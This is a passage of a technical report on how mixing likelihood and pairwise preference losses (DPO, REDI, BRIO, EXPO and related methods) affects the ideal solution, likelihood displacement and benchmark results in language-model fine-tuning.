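and its minimum is at $a = p$ and $b = 1-p$. The ideal model reproduces the vote.

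The reference-free pair loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$-p\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{a}{b}\right) - (1-p)\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\beta\log(a/b)) = p$, and therefore

$$\frac{a}{b} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\beta = 1$, the ratio is 7 to 3. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 have this ratio, but so do 0.07 and 0.03, with the remaining 0.9 on answers that nobody compared.

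At $\beta = 1$, the likelihood solution already has the ratio that the pair loss requires. That solution minimizes both losses, so sweeping $\tau$ would leave it at 0.7 and 0.3 until the likelihood term disappears at $\tau = 1$.

For other values of $\beta$, the two losses have different optima. If the likelihood loss has any weight, the optimal solution still puts all the probability on A and B, so the probability of A fully describes it. The table gives this probability for $p = 0.7$.

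| τ | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 | 0.626 | 0.700 | 0.718 |
| 0.9 | 0.607 | 0.700 | 0.842 |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.700 | 0.999 |
| approaching 1 | 0.604 | 0.700 | 0.9998 |

A small $\beta$ exaggerates the preference, and a large $\beta$ flattens it. The loss multiplies the log-probability gap by $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the gap must be ten times as large as at $\beta = 1$ to fit the same 70% vote, and the odds become about 4,800 to 1.

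The shape of the path also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 2$, about three quarters of the movement has happened by $\tau = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a typical value for DPO, there is hardly any movement before $\tau = 0.5$, and most of it comes after $\tau = 0.8$. A threshold found close to $\tau = 1$ in an experiment might therefore be only a consequence of $\beta$.

### When each pair has one label

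All this assumes repeated votes on the same pair. Many preference datasets record only one judgement per pair, so $p$ is 1 in the data even if a second judge would have disagreed. The likelihood loss is then lowest when the chosen answer has probability 1, and the pair loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, for any $\beta$.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers. The reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only label ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss is zero for a model that assigns 0.2, 0 and 0.8, even though this model produces the chosen answer less often than the reference did and puts most of its probability on the unlabeled third answer. The likelihood loss is zero only for a model that assigns 1, 0 and 0.

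But the DPO loss is also zero at 1, 0 and 0, so the likelihood solution is the ideal solution for every mixture with $\tau$ below 1. On single-label data, the theory of ideal solutions therefore predicts that the mixing weight has no effect until the likelihood term vanishes.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, that with one label per pair the minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference model for any positive $\beta$. In practice, DPO models still stay near their reference models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to implicit constraints in training, such as early stopping.

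A gradual effect of $\tau$ on such data must therefore come from something the ideal case leaves out. Training may stop long before the minimum, and answers share parameters. Similar prompts with conflicting labels may also act like repeated votes on one prompt, which would give results similar to those in the table above.

### Likelihood displacement

Yin and colleagues' example shows that a pair loss permits likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer's probability falls while its lead over the rejected answer grows. The pair loss can even reward this displacement. In the earlier example at $\beta = 1$, both answers became ten times less probable and the pair loss stayed at 0.405. If the chosen answer's probability again falls from 0.2 to 0.02 but the rejected answer's falls from 0.1 to 0.002, the pair loss drops to 0.095, because the chosen answer's lead has grown from a factor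 of 2 to a factor of 10. The likelihood loss still rises from 1.609 to 3.912.

The mixed loss is $1.609 - 1.204\tau$ before the change and $3.912 - 3.817\tau$ after it. The displaced model has the lower loss only when $\tau$ exceeds about 0.88, which leaves likelihood less than about 12% of the weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference loss differs less between the two models, so $\tau$ must exceed about 0.97.

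This comparison of two end states doesn't show whether training moves from one to the other. If each answer had its own independent score, training wouldn't make that move. A preference-training step that raises the chosen answer's score by $g$ and lowers the rejected answer's by $g$ would change the chosen answer's log-probability by about $g(1 - \pi_w + \pi_l)$, which is always positive. So for a single pair, displacement can occur only if answers share parameters.

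In a real model they do. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues derive the rates of change under small steps:

$$\dot z_w = d_w\|g_w\|^2 - d_l\, g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad \dot z_l = d_w\, g_w\!\cdot g_l - d_l\|g_l\|^2$$

The first term in each expression comes from raising the chosen answer's probability, and the second from lowering the rejected answer's. When the two gradients point in similar directions, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive, and lowering the rejected answer's probability also pulls down the chosen answer's, an effect called gradient entanglement. Chen and colleagues found that $g_w \cdot g_l$ is typically positive in fine-tuning.

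In a constructed example, $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 1.5, the cosine between them is 0.8, and $d_w$ stays fixed at 1.

| $d_l/d_w$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood) | +1.00 | +1.20 |
| 0.4 | +0.52 | +0.30 |
| 0.7 | +0.16 | −0.38 |
| 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −1.05 |

Both answers become more likely when the ratio is below 0.53, and both become less likely when it is above 0.83. The chosen answer becomes more likely while the rejected one becomes less likely only when the ratio is between these values. In this setting, likelihood training narrows the chosen answer's lead because the rejected answer's likelihood rises faster.

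Yin and colleagues argue that raising the probability of the chosen answer lowers the model's confidence in all other answers, since probabilities sum to one. But this constrains only the total, so a rejected answer that closely resembles the chosen one can gain probability while unrelated answers lose it.

The position of the middle region depends on the pair. If the two gradients had equal length, the DPO ratio of 1 would always lie inside it. Displacement occurs in DPO only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's by a factor of more than one over the cosine of the angle between them. This is more likely when the rejected answer is long or improbable.

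Training runs fit this account fairly well. On Pythia-2.8B, Chen and colleagues often saw the probabilities of both answers fall under DPO, while CPO, which adds a likelihood term, could make both rise. They also rescaled the pushes during training to keep the ratio near the centre of the middle region. On Mistral-7B, this raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%.

Most of that gain came from fixing a model that had failed. The unadjusted DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about what guessing would give. SimPO had not failed in this way, and the same adjustment changed its average by 0.01 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained half a point. Keeping the chosen answer's probability up seems to help more by preventing a failure than by adding ability.

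Yin and colleagues measured displacement on three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on 2,500 pairs and, every 100 updates, recorded the log-probabilities of the answers in 500 of those pairs and of similar answers. SFT raised the probability of the chosen answers. DPO lowered the probability of every kind of answer they tracked, with the rejected answers falling most and the chosen answers falling even after SFT. The lost probability went to the output that was already most likely under the model, which researchers call the squeezing effect.

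Whether this does harm depends on that output. If the chosen program passes every test, moving probability away from it makes a correct program less likely and gains nothing. If the chosen program is merely the fastest one in the dataset, the probability may move to a faster one. Yin and colleagues therefore expected SFT alone to suffice for correctness, security and code smells (signs of poor design), and SFT followed by DPO to do better for efficiency, complexity and conciseness. Their experiments on these six tasks supported both expectations. Objective and data therefore interact, since the value of the preference loss depends on whether the chosen answers can still be improved.

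### From the reference model to the preference optimum

Papers on preference training often discuss another kind of interpolation, which is easy to confuse with a change of loss. In DPO, lowering $\beta$ from a large value to a small one moves the ideal solution from the reference model towards the answers that judges prefer. This path runs between two models, the reference policy and the preference optimum, and the loss remains a preference loss throughout.

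Hu and colleagues define two standards for such a path. Both require the ideal solution to approach the reference model at one end and to move between the extremes in between. They differ at the other end:

- Under the weak interpolation criterion, the solution approaches a model that always gives the single most preferred answer.
- Under the strong interpolation criterion, it approaches the optimal policy $\pi^*$ itself, including the probabilities of the less preferred answers.

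Here $\pi^*$ is the policy whose probabilities match the votes, so that judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with frequency $\pi^*(y_1)/(\pi^*(y_1)+\pi^*(y_2))$.

DPO meets the weak criterion when every preference frequency lies strictly between 0 and 1. It cannot meet the strong one, and neither can any loss that depends on the model only through its changes relative to the reference. The proof is short. For a pair of answers, the minimum of such a loss has the form

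$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = e^{B(\beta)}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $B(\beta)$ is the gap that the loss demands. To reach $\pi^*$ from any reference model, the left side must stop depending on the reference as $\beta$ goes to zero. While $B$ stays finite, the reference ratio remains as a factor. If $B$ becomes infinite, the reference no longer matters, but one answer then has all the probability.

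The same factor introduces error where the reference model is already right. If 70% of judges prefer A and the reference gives A a probability of exactly 0.7, DPO with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the reference's odds of 7 to 3 by the judges' odds of 7 to 3, which raises A's probability to 0.845. Hu and colleagues prove that a DPO-type loss can't in general improve on the reference for prompts where it is poor without also moving away from it on some prompts where it is good.

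One version of their alternative, EXPO, adds the reference-free pair loss at $\beta = 1$ to a likelihood loss on answers sampled from the reference model. This is the kind of mixed loss this report follows, except that the likelihood term trains on unlabelled samples instead of chosen answers. Its likelihood endpoint is the reference model, and its preference endpoint is $\pi^*$.

The test problem had three answers, with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With almost no weight on the reference, EXPO converged close to the true probabilities, while DPO put all the probability on the first answer.

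The earlier agreement at $\beta = 1$ need not hold with more than two answers. In the same problem, if the data contain all three pairs equally often, likelihood training on the winners gives 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13, because it depends only on how often each answer won, regardless of opponent. The pair loss gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so $\tau$ can change the ideal solution even at $\beta = 1$.

The strong criterion matters if a model should give varied answers, each in proportion to how much people like it. For a question with one best answer, the weak criterion may be enough. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the mixed version of EXPO gave slightly more varied answers than DPO. Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between answers to one prompt, was 0.90 for EXPO and 0.93 for DPO. Those data have one label per pair, so the theorem's conditions don't hold and the small difference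 is a weak test of it.

### When failures add something to successes

Tasks where each answer either succeeds or fails give a more direct prediction about the mixing weight. Success conditioning is likelihood training on only the sampled answers that succeeded. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) ask when adding a comparison with failed answers improves on success conditioning. They analyse a loss of the same form as SLiC-HF. A hinge with margin $\delta$ ranks a success above a failure, and a likelihood term with weight $\lambda$ trains on the success, so $\tau = 1/(1+\lambda)$. A reweighted version measures both log-probabilities in the hinge relative to the base model that produced the samples, as DPO does.

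Their main theorem covers one-step problems, where the model makes one choice and receives one outcome. Writing a whole answer counts as one step if the answer is treated as a single choice. Once $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are both large enough, the ideal solution of either version succeeds at least as often as success conditioning, and strictly more often unless all the answers that can succeed do so equally often.

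The reason is easiest to see when every answer sometimes succeeds and the margin is so large that the hinge never switches off. Let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be the base model's distributions of successful and failed answers. The loss is then a weighted sum of log-probabilities, and its minimum is

$$\pi = \pi^+ + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(\pi^+ - \pi^-)$$

provided that $\lambda$ is large enough to keep every probability positive. The comparison with failures moves probability further towards answers that are more common among successes than among failures. Since $1/\lambda = \tau/(1-\tau)$, the benefit starts as soon as $\tau$ rises above zero and at first grows in proportion to it.

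If a base model chooses equally often between two answers that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, it succeeds 60% of the time. Success conditioning raises the probability of choosing the better answer from 0.5 to 0.667 and the success rate to 66.7%. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\delta = 2$, the mixed loss raises them to 0.875 and 75%.

With a small margin, the comparison can leave the model worse than no training would. Some pairs are misleading because the better answer failed by chance and the worse one succeeded. Pairs that favour the better answer stop contributing once its lead reaches $\delta$, but the misleading pairs continue to reduce that lead. Suppose the base model gives the better answer a probability of 0.9, which is a lead of 2.2 in log-probability. Training on the unweighted hinge alone with $\delta = 1$ lowers that probability to 0.73.

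The reweighted version avoids this failure. Sarangi and Sinha prove that its ideal solution never succeeds less often than the base model, for any $\lambda$ and $\delta$, even in problems with many steps. But it can still succeed less often than success conditioning. With two answers that succeed at rates $q_1 > q_2$, this happens for every $\lambda$ whenever $\delta$ is below $\log(q_1/q_2)$, which is 0.69 in the example above.

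The main theorem fails in multi-step problems. Sarangi and Sinha construct a multi-step problem in which success conditioning beats both versions for every finite $\lambda$ and every $\delta$. The loss scores an early choice by how often it led to success under the base model, but the choice's real value depends on what the trained model does afterwards. This could matter for agents that take a series of actions and receive new information between them.

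The theorem is also uninformative when a checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, as in most mathematics and coding tasks. Every successful answer then has a success rate of 1, so ideal success conditioning always succeeds. If comparing successes with failures helps on such tasks, as the REDI results suggest it can, the reason must be limited data, limited capacity or incomplete training.

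Sarangi and Sinha's own experiments used graded rewards. A BART-large model generated identifiers for passages in MS MARCO, a collection of 8.84 million, and a separate ranking model scored the passages. Sarangi and Sinha tested nine likelihood weights, from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 8$ ($\tau$ from 1 to 0.11), and five margins from 0.1 to 10. Each run started from one of three checkpoints of a single earlier training run. The table shows the expected reward for runs from the first and last checkpoints, averaged over three seeds.

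| Training | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| Success conditioning | 0.647 | 0.695 |
| DPO plus likelihood | 0.527 | 0.657 |
| Unweighted hinge plus likelihood | 0.683 | 0.720 |
| Reweighted hinge plus likelihood | 0.684 | 0.723 |

The hinge losses overtook success conditioning at high likelihood weights, and large margins did better than small ones, as the theorem predicts. The hinge results come from the best of 45 settings, chosen on validation data, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. DPO plus likelihood did worse than success conditioning from both checkpoints, so adding a preference term does not always improve results.

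The results support another prediction only weakly. In one-step problems, the reweighted version should do at least as well as the unweighted one when the base model already favours the better answers, and no better when it favours the worse ones. The reweighted version's advantage was 0.001 at the early checkpoint, 0.004 at the middle one and 0.002 at the final one, with standard errors of about 0.001.

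The best value of $\tau$ also depended on whether it was chosen by recall (the share of relevant passages that appear in the top 100) or by expected reward. With small margins, recall was high at low likelihood weights and fell quickly as the weight grew. With larger margins, recall peaked at an intermediate weight.

### One loss after the other

Most developers train with one loss and then the other instead of mixing them. The second stage undoes part of the first, and Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that this can keep the model from minimizing the mixed loss. For some datasets, DPO followed by equally long SFT stays a fixed distance above that minimum for every $\tau$ strictly between 0 and 1, however long both stages last.

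Training on both losses together avoids the problem but takes more time and memory. Fernando and colleagues propose ALRIGHT, which chooses one loss at random for each update, DPO with probability $\tau$ and SFT otherwise. The average update is the same as for the mixed loss, and the gap to the minimum shrinks roughly as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates. A variant, MAXRIGHT, trains on whichever loss is further from its best value, after weighting by $\tau$ and $1-\tau$.

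Both proofs assume that the model is a softmax over fixed features, as if only the last layer were trained. The experiments violated that assumption by training adapters inside Llama-3-8B, but the predicted ordering still appeared. At $\tau = 0.5$, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the sequentially trained model's answers to the dataset's own in 65.6% of comparisons. The figure was 84.2% for the mixed loss, 85.8% for ALRIGHT and 86.1% for MAXRIGHT. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by less than a point.

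This gap reflects different datasets as well as different losses, since the DPO stage used human preference data and the SFT stage used instructions answered by GPT-4. If both stages used the same single-label pairs, a sufficiently flexible model could minimise both losses at once, so the losses would not have to conflict, whichever stage came first.

### The likelihood term as a constraint

A developer can use the mixing weight to enforce a limit as well as to express how much they value each objective. In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to pick random numbers from a given range and added a likelihood term to several preference losses. Without this term, which they relate to constrained optimisation, the model tended to produce numbers outside the range.

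In that reading, the aim is to minimise the preference loss while keeping the likelihood loss below some limit $\varepsilon$. The standard method adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}} - \varepsilon), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

This is the weighted sum plus a constant. But the limit now determines $\lambda$, which is zero whenever preference training alone would stay within the limit.

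For the pair with a 70% vote, the lowest possible likelihood loss is 0.611. If the limit is 0.674, the right mixture at $\beta = 0.1$ is $\tau = 0.9$, which gives A a probability of 0.842. At $\beta = 2$, the preference solution that puts all its probability on A and B has a likelihood loss of 0.631, so it meets the limit without any likelihood term. The same limit leads to different mixing weights at different values of $\beta$, which is another reason not to carry a value of $\tau$ from one loss to another.

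A fixed weight enforces a limit only roughly, because the multiplier required can change as the model changes. Yin and colleagues' adaptive loss enforces the limit more closely by setting $\tau$ to the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities for the answer. An answer averaging 0.3 per token therefore gets a preference share of 0.3. If the answer becomes improbable, the likelihood term dominates again. In their code experiments, this loss raised the chosen answer's probability while lowering the rejected answer's early in training.

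## Sweeping the mix on a fixed set of answer pairs

The most direct way to test these predictions is to train several models on the same answers and change only the weight of one part of the loss. In the published sweeps, task scores usually rise with the preference weight and peak shortly before the loss becomes purely preference-based, where training or text generation can break down. Most sweeps stop before they reach a pure likelihood loss or use the starting model in its place, so they give little evidence on how a mixture compares with equally long likelihood training.

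### An early sweep in news summarisation

Researchers swept such mixtures before DPO existed. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) started from BART, a language model that could already summarise news articles. It combined a likelihood loss on the human-written summary with a contrastive loss on several summaries generated by BART itself. These candidates are ranked by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the human summary. The contrastive loss penalises each pair in which the better candidate's length-normalised log-probability does not exceed the other's by a margin that grows with their difference in rank. With weight 1 on the likelihood loss and $c$ on the contrastive loss, $\tau = c/(1+c)$.

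| Contrastive weight | τ | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.29 | 21.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 45.08 | 21.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 46.01 | 22.22 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 47.22 | 23.31 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 47.78 | 23.55 |
| 1000 | 0.999 | 46.83 | 22.17 |

The scores rise smoothly over most of the range. A contrastive share of 9% brings nearly a quarter of the total gain in ROUGE-1, and an even mix brings half. The scores peak at $\tau = 0.99$ and then drop quickly, with ROUGE-2 returning to about its level at $\tau = 0.5$. Liu and colleagues argue that the model still needs the likelihood term because it generates one token at a time, while the contrastive loss compares only whole summaries.

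With the contrastive loss alone, the model could no longer write summaries. Its reported ROUGE-1 of 47.28 comes from a different task, in which it chose among summaries that BART had generated. The score at weight 0 belongs to the original BART model, which had none of the further training that the other models received.

Liu and colleagues also used ROUGE to rank the training candidates, which gave the contrastive models an advantage on this test. That advantage explains little of the gain, because ROUGE-1 still reached 47.53 when they ranked the candidates by BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words.

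Some of the human summaries contain the phrase "click here", left over from web pages. The original BART model picked up the phrase through the likelihood loss and produced it in 96 of 11,490 test summaries. The model trained at the best mixture never produced it, although its likelihood term still trained on human summaries from the same source. Candidates with the phrase rarely scored well, so the contrastive term probably taught the model to avoid it.

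The best mixture also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence in its tokens and how often they are right. The average gap between the two fell from 0.41 to 0.27. But Liu and colleagues measured this only for the original model and the best mixture, so how calibration varies between them is unknown.

### Raising the weight on wrong solutions

The REDI loss of Xu and colleagues, which keeps the weight on the rejected answer at a constant $\alpha$, gives a cleaner sweep. Every run started from a checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained for three epochs on the 78,000 correct solutions, which a stronger model had generated. Each run then made one pass over the 53,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

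| α | Learning rate | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $10^{-6}$ | Stays near the starting level |
| 0.5 | $10^{-6}$ | Peaks at about 79.8% |
| 0.5 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | Peaks slightly higher |
| 0.8 | $10^{-6}$ | Highest peak of the α = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 runs, no collapse |
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ | Peaks at about 80.8%, then collapses |
| 1 | $10^{-7}$ | Stable, with a lower peak than at $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |

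At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, increasing the weight $\alpha$ on wrong solutions helped up to 0.8, but full weight made the model collapse. Full weight was usable at smaller learning rates, so the collapse depends on both $\alpha$ and the learning rate. DPO showed a similar trade-off when Xu and colleagues matched the initial step sizes. With $\beta = 0.001$, it peaked at about 80.9% and then collapsed, while with $\beta = 0.1$ it stayed stable but peaked at 78.3%.

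The run at $\alpha = 0.8$ did better than the run at $\alpha = 0.5$ with the higher learning rate, even though its total push on the wrong solutions, measured as $\alpha$ times the learning rate, was smaller ($0.8 \times 10^{-6}$ against $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$). A larger push therefore does not explain the advantage of $\alpha = 0.8$. Xu and colleagues conclude that the direction of the update matters more than its size, which is plausible but rests on one pair of runs.

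For the final comparison, they took the best checkpoint of each method and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | MATH-500 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (three epochs of likelihood) | 76.7 | 41.9 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 47.2 |
| SimPO | 81.1 | 47.2 |
| REDI, α = 1 | 81.7 | 47.7 |
| REDI, α = 0.8 | 81.7 | 48.3 |
| Five epochs of likelihood, no pairs | 80.4 | 45.8 |

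Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.8 gains 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. That error covers only the randomness in sampling answers, not the differences between repeated training runs. The two models also used different learning rates, $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ respectively. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.8 may therefore help mainly by allowing larger training steps.

### The missing run at α = 0

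Xu and colleagues did not run $\alpha = 0$ on the pairs, so the sweep has no likelihood endpoint. The closest substitute is the five-epoch model in the last row, which was trained with likelihood alone. It gained 3.9 points over the three-epoch model, about three fifths of what REDI gained. The two additional epochs took a similar amount of compute to the REDI stage, 40 GPU-hours compared with 33. But the five-epoch model trained on more problems, with larger batches and a peak learning rate 50 times as high, so REDI's 2.5-point lead over it is only a rough estimate of what the wrong solutions add.

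The run at $\alpha = 0.2$ may have stayed flat because a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ was too low for a loss so close to likelihood. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the lack of progress to likelihood training having almost reached its limit, but this is doubtful because their own five-epoch model gained several more points from likelihood training.

The five-epoch model gives better evidence that the wrong solutions help. Its accuracy had levelled off, but applying REDI raised the average from 45.8 to 49.5. More passes over the same correct solutions would probably not have done this. A run at $\alpha = 0$, with its own tuned learning rate, would show how much of the 3.7-point gain comes from the wrong solutions and how much from a second stage of training.

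### Accuracy and answer probability can part ways

At $\alpha = 0.8$, the log-probabilities of both correct and incorrect solutions fell steadily while accuracy rose. In the collapsed run at $\alpha = 1$, both log-probabilities fell sharply and accuracy also fell. Likelihood displacement alone is therefore a poor warning sign in this setting, and the speed of the fall is more informative.

Xu and colleagues examined the $\alpha = 0.8$ run more closely on eight prompts. The model became more confident in the first 400 to 600 steps. Within the correct solutions, tokens that were already improbable tended to lose the most probability, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a token's initial log-probability and its change. This resembles the squeezing effect that Yin and colleagues saw in code models, but eight prompts are too few to establish it.

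Such sharpening could reduce the range of problems a model can solve in several attempts. The usual test is pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it rose from 71.1% at the starting point to 73.5% at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 74.0% at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.8$, it rose from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME24 (four more of its 30 problems) but fell from 86.7% to 81.9% on AMC23. Using the rejected solutions did not reduce the range of solvable problems overall, and pass@16 gives no reason to prefer 0.8 to 1. Average answer length fell slightly.

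### Adding a little likelihood to DPO

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) started from the preference loss and added a small amount of likelihood. They trained a Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback with DPO plus $\lambda$ times a likelihood loss on the chosen answer, trying $\lambda$ values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The best AlpacaEval 2 score came at $\lambda = 0.03$, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.97$.

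| Measure | DPO | DPO plus likelihood, λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, corrected for length | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| Raw win rate | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Chosen answer more probable than rejected | 55.9% | 56.3% |

Even this small gain is probably slightly overstated, because $\lambda$ was chosen on the same benchmark. The length-corrected rate rose while the raw rate did not change, which suggests that the answers became shorter. HyPO, the paper's proposed method, ignores the reference model on pairs where that model favours the rejected answer. Its basic form reached a length-corrected rate of 28.8%, so changing how DPO uses its reference model helped more than adding likelihood.

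Yuan and colleagues stopped at $\lambda = 0.5$ because the two loss terms were then about equal at the start of training, and they thought the likelihood term should not dominate. Equal losses don't mean equal gradients, but they do let us estimate the likelihood loss. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the likelihood loss must have been about 1.4 before weighting by $\lambda$. That is reasonable for an average per token but far too low for a sum over a whole answer.

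For an answer of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.03 on this average adds 0.00015 to the upward push $d_w$. With $\beta = 0.01$, as in the paper's direct comparison of DPO and HyPO, the DPO term initially contributes 0.005, so the best setting changed the first updates by about 3%. Even at $\lambda = 0.5$, the DPO term would supply two thirds of the push on the chosen answer, so the sweep covers only mixes near DPO.

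### How a fixed likelihood weight takes over

A likelihood term summed over tokens can cause the reverse problem, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show. Let $m = \beta[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]$ be the margin inside the DPO loss. The upward push on the chosen answer is then

$$d_w = \beta\,\sigma(-m) + \lambda$$

Only the DPO part, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the likelihood part is 20 times as large as the DPO part at the first step and about 210 times as large when $m$ reaches 3.

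A smaller weight delays the takeover. If $\lambda$ is below $\beta/2$, DPO starts ahead, and likelihood overtakes it when

$$m = \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda} - 1\right)$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.03$, the likelihood term overtakes DPO at a margin of 0.85. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the averaged likelihood term would overtake DPO only at a margin of about 4.2. With $\beta = 0.01$, that margin is a lead of roughly 420 in total log-probability relative to the reference model, which a single epoch is unlikely to produce.

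Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback to make the late stage visible. DPO lowered the probability of both answers. Adding likelihood to the loss pushed the probability of the chosen answers towards one and that of the rejected answers towards zero. The KL divergence from the reference model became large under both losses. These results fit their analysis, but repeating so few examples so many times exaggerates the effect.

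In ordinary training, the likelihood term made little difference. On IFEval, a test of 541 instructions whose results can be checked automatically, it raised the total score from 25.3 to 26.0 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.7 to 73.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, after training on a reasoning dataset, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 26.9% with the term. Each result comes from one run.

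Cho and colleagues' alternative, Bounded-DPO, is itself a graded loss. It replaces the rejected answer's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture, $\mu\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. At $\mu = 1$ this is DPO. At $\mu = 0$ only the chosen answer matters, and each pair's gradient points in the likelihood direction. Differentiating the loss gives the ratio of the two pushes:

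$$\frac{d_l}{d_w} = \frac{\mu\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\mu\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The ratio starts at $\mu$ and falls as the rejected answer becomes less probable. With $\mu = 0.5$, it drops to 0.09 once that answer has a tenth of its original probability. In a 200-token answer, this happens when the probability of each token falls by only about 1% on average, so the loss soon acts almost entirely on the chosen answer.

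In a sweep over $\mu$, Bounded-DPO beat DPO at every value tested, and 0.5 was best on both IFEval and GSM8K. The best value again lies between the endpoints, but the rejected answer has much less influence over a whole run than one might expect from a value of 0.5. *CLORE* (2026) similarly found that an intermediate value worked best when moving from reinforcement learning towards DPO. A DPO weight of 0.05 gave a better balance between accuracy and answer length than 0 or 0.2.

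Removing the likelihood term entirely gives stronger support for keeping some likelihood. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) proposes a loss that combines a margin between the two answers, a penalty that stops rejected tokens from becoming too improbable, and a likelihood term with weight 0.1. On Gemma3-4B, removing the likelihood term lowered the score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of ten, from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing any other component lowered it by at most 0.41. Removing the likelihood term also lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 13.1% to 11.1%, with an uncertainty of about one point on each figure.

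These runs used a single random seed, and slightly changing the exponent in the penalty on rejected tokens moved MT-Bench by up to half a point, which is less than the drop of 0.94. SimPO, which has no likelihood term, scored below the SFT model in several of Afanasyev and Iov's tests, most severely on Arena-Hard with Gemma3-4B, where SimPO won 0.7% of comparisons and the SFT model won 7.6%.

### A likelihood run under another name

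One experiment supplies the likelihood endpoint that the sweeps lack, although its designers present it as a preference method. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, give each answer a score $s$, which is its log-probability plus a constant computed from the reference model. Their loss, MMPO, is

$$-\log\left(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\right) - \log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

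The second term equals $-s_w + \log(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l})$, by the identity that linked the pair loss to likelihood earlier. The two logarithms of sums cancel, leaving $-s_w$. Constants have no gradient, so MMPO trains the model exactly as likelihood training on the chosen answers would, and the rejected answers have no effect.

This also explains why Najafi and Fyshe found MMPO so insensitive to $\beta$, which enters only through the constants. Their comparison with DPO is close to the control missing from the SimPO experiments, which would have been a second round of likelihood training on the chosen answers, mostly from UltraFeedback. They trained models of four sizes for five epochs, with a learning rate tuned for each method. The table gives each method's highest win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 questions, followed by its average accuracy on ten general tests at that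 point.

| Parameters | Likelihood (MMPO) | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 68.1%, 34.1% | 16.3%, 32.8% |
| 360 million | 67.5%, 36.5% | 71.8%, 35.0% |
| 1 billion | 67.3%, 43.9% | 51.5%, 43.7% |
| 8 billion | 63.4%, 54.8% | 64.5%, 57.4% |

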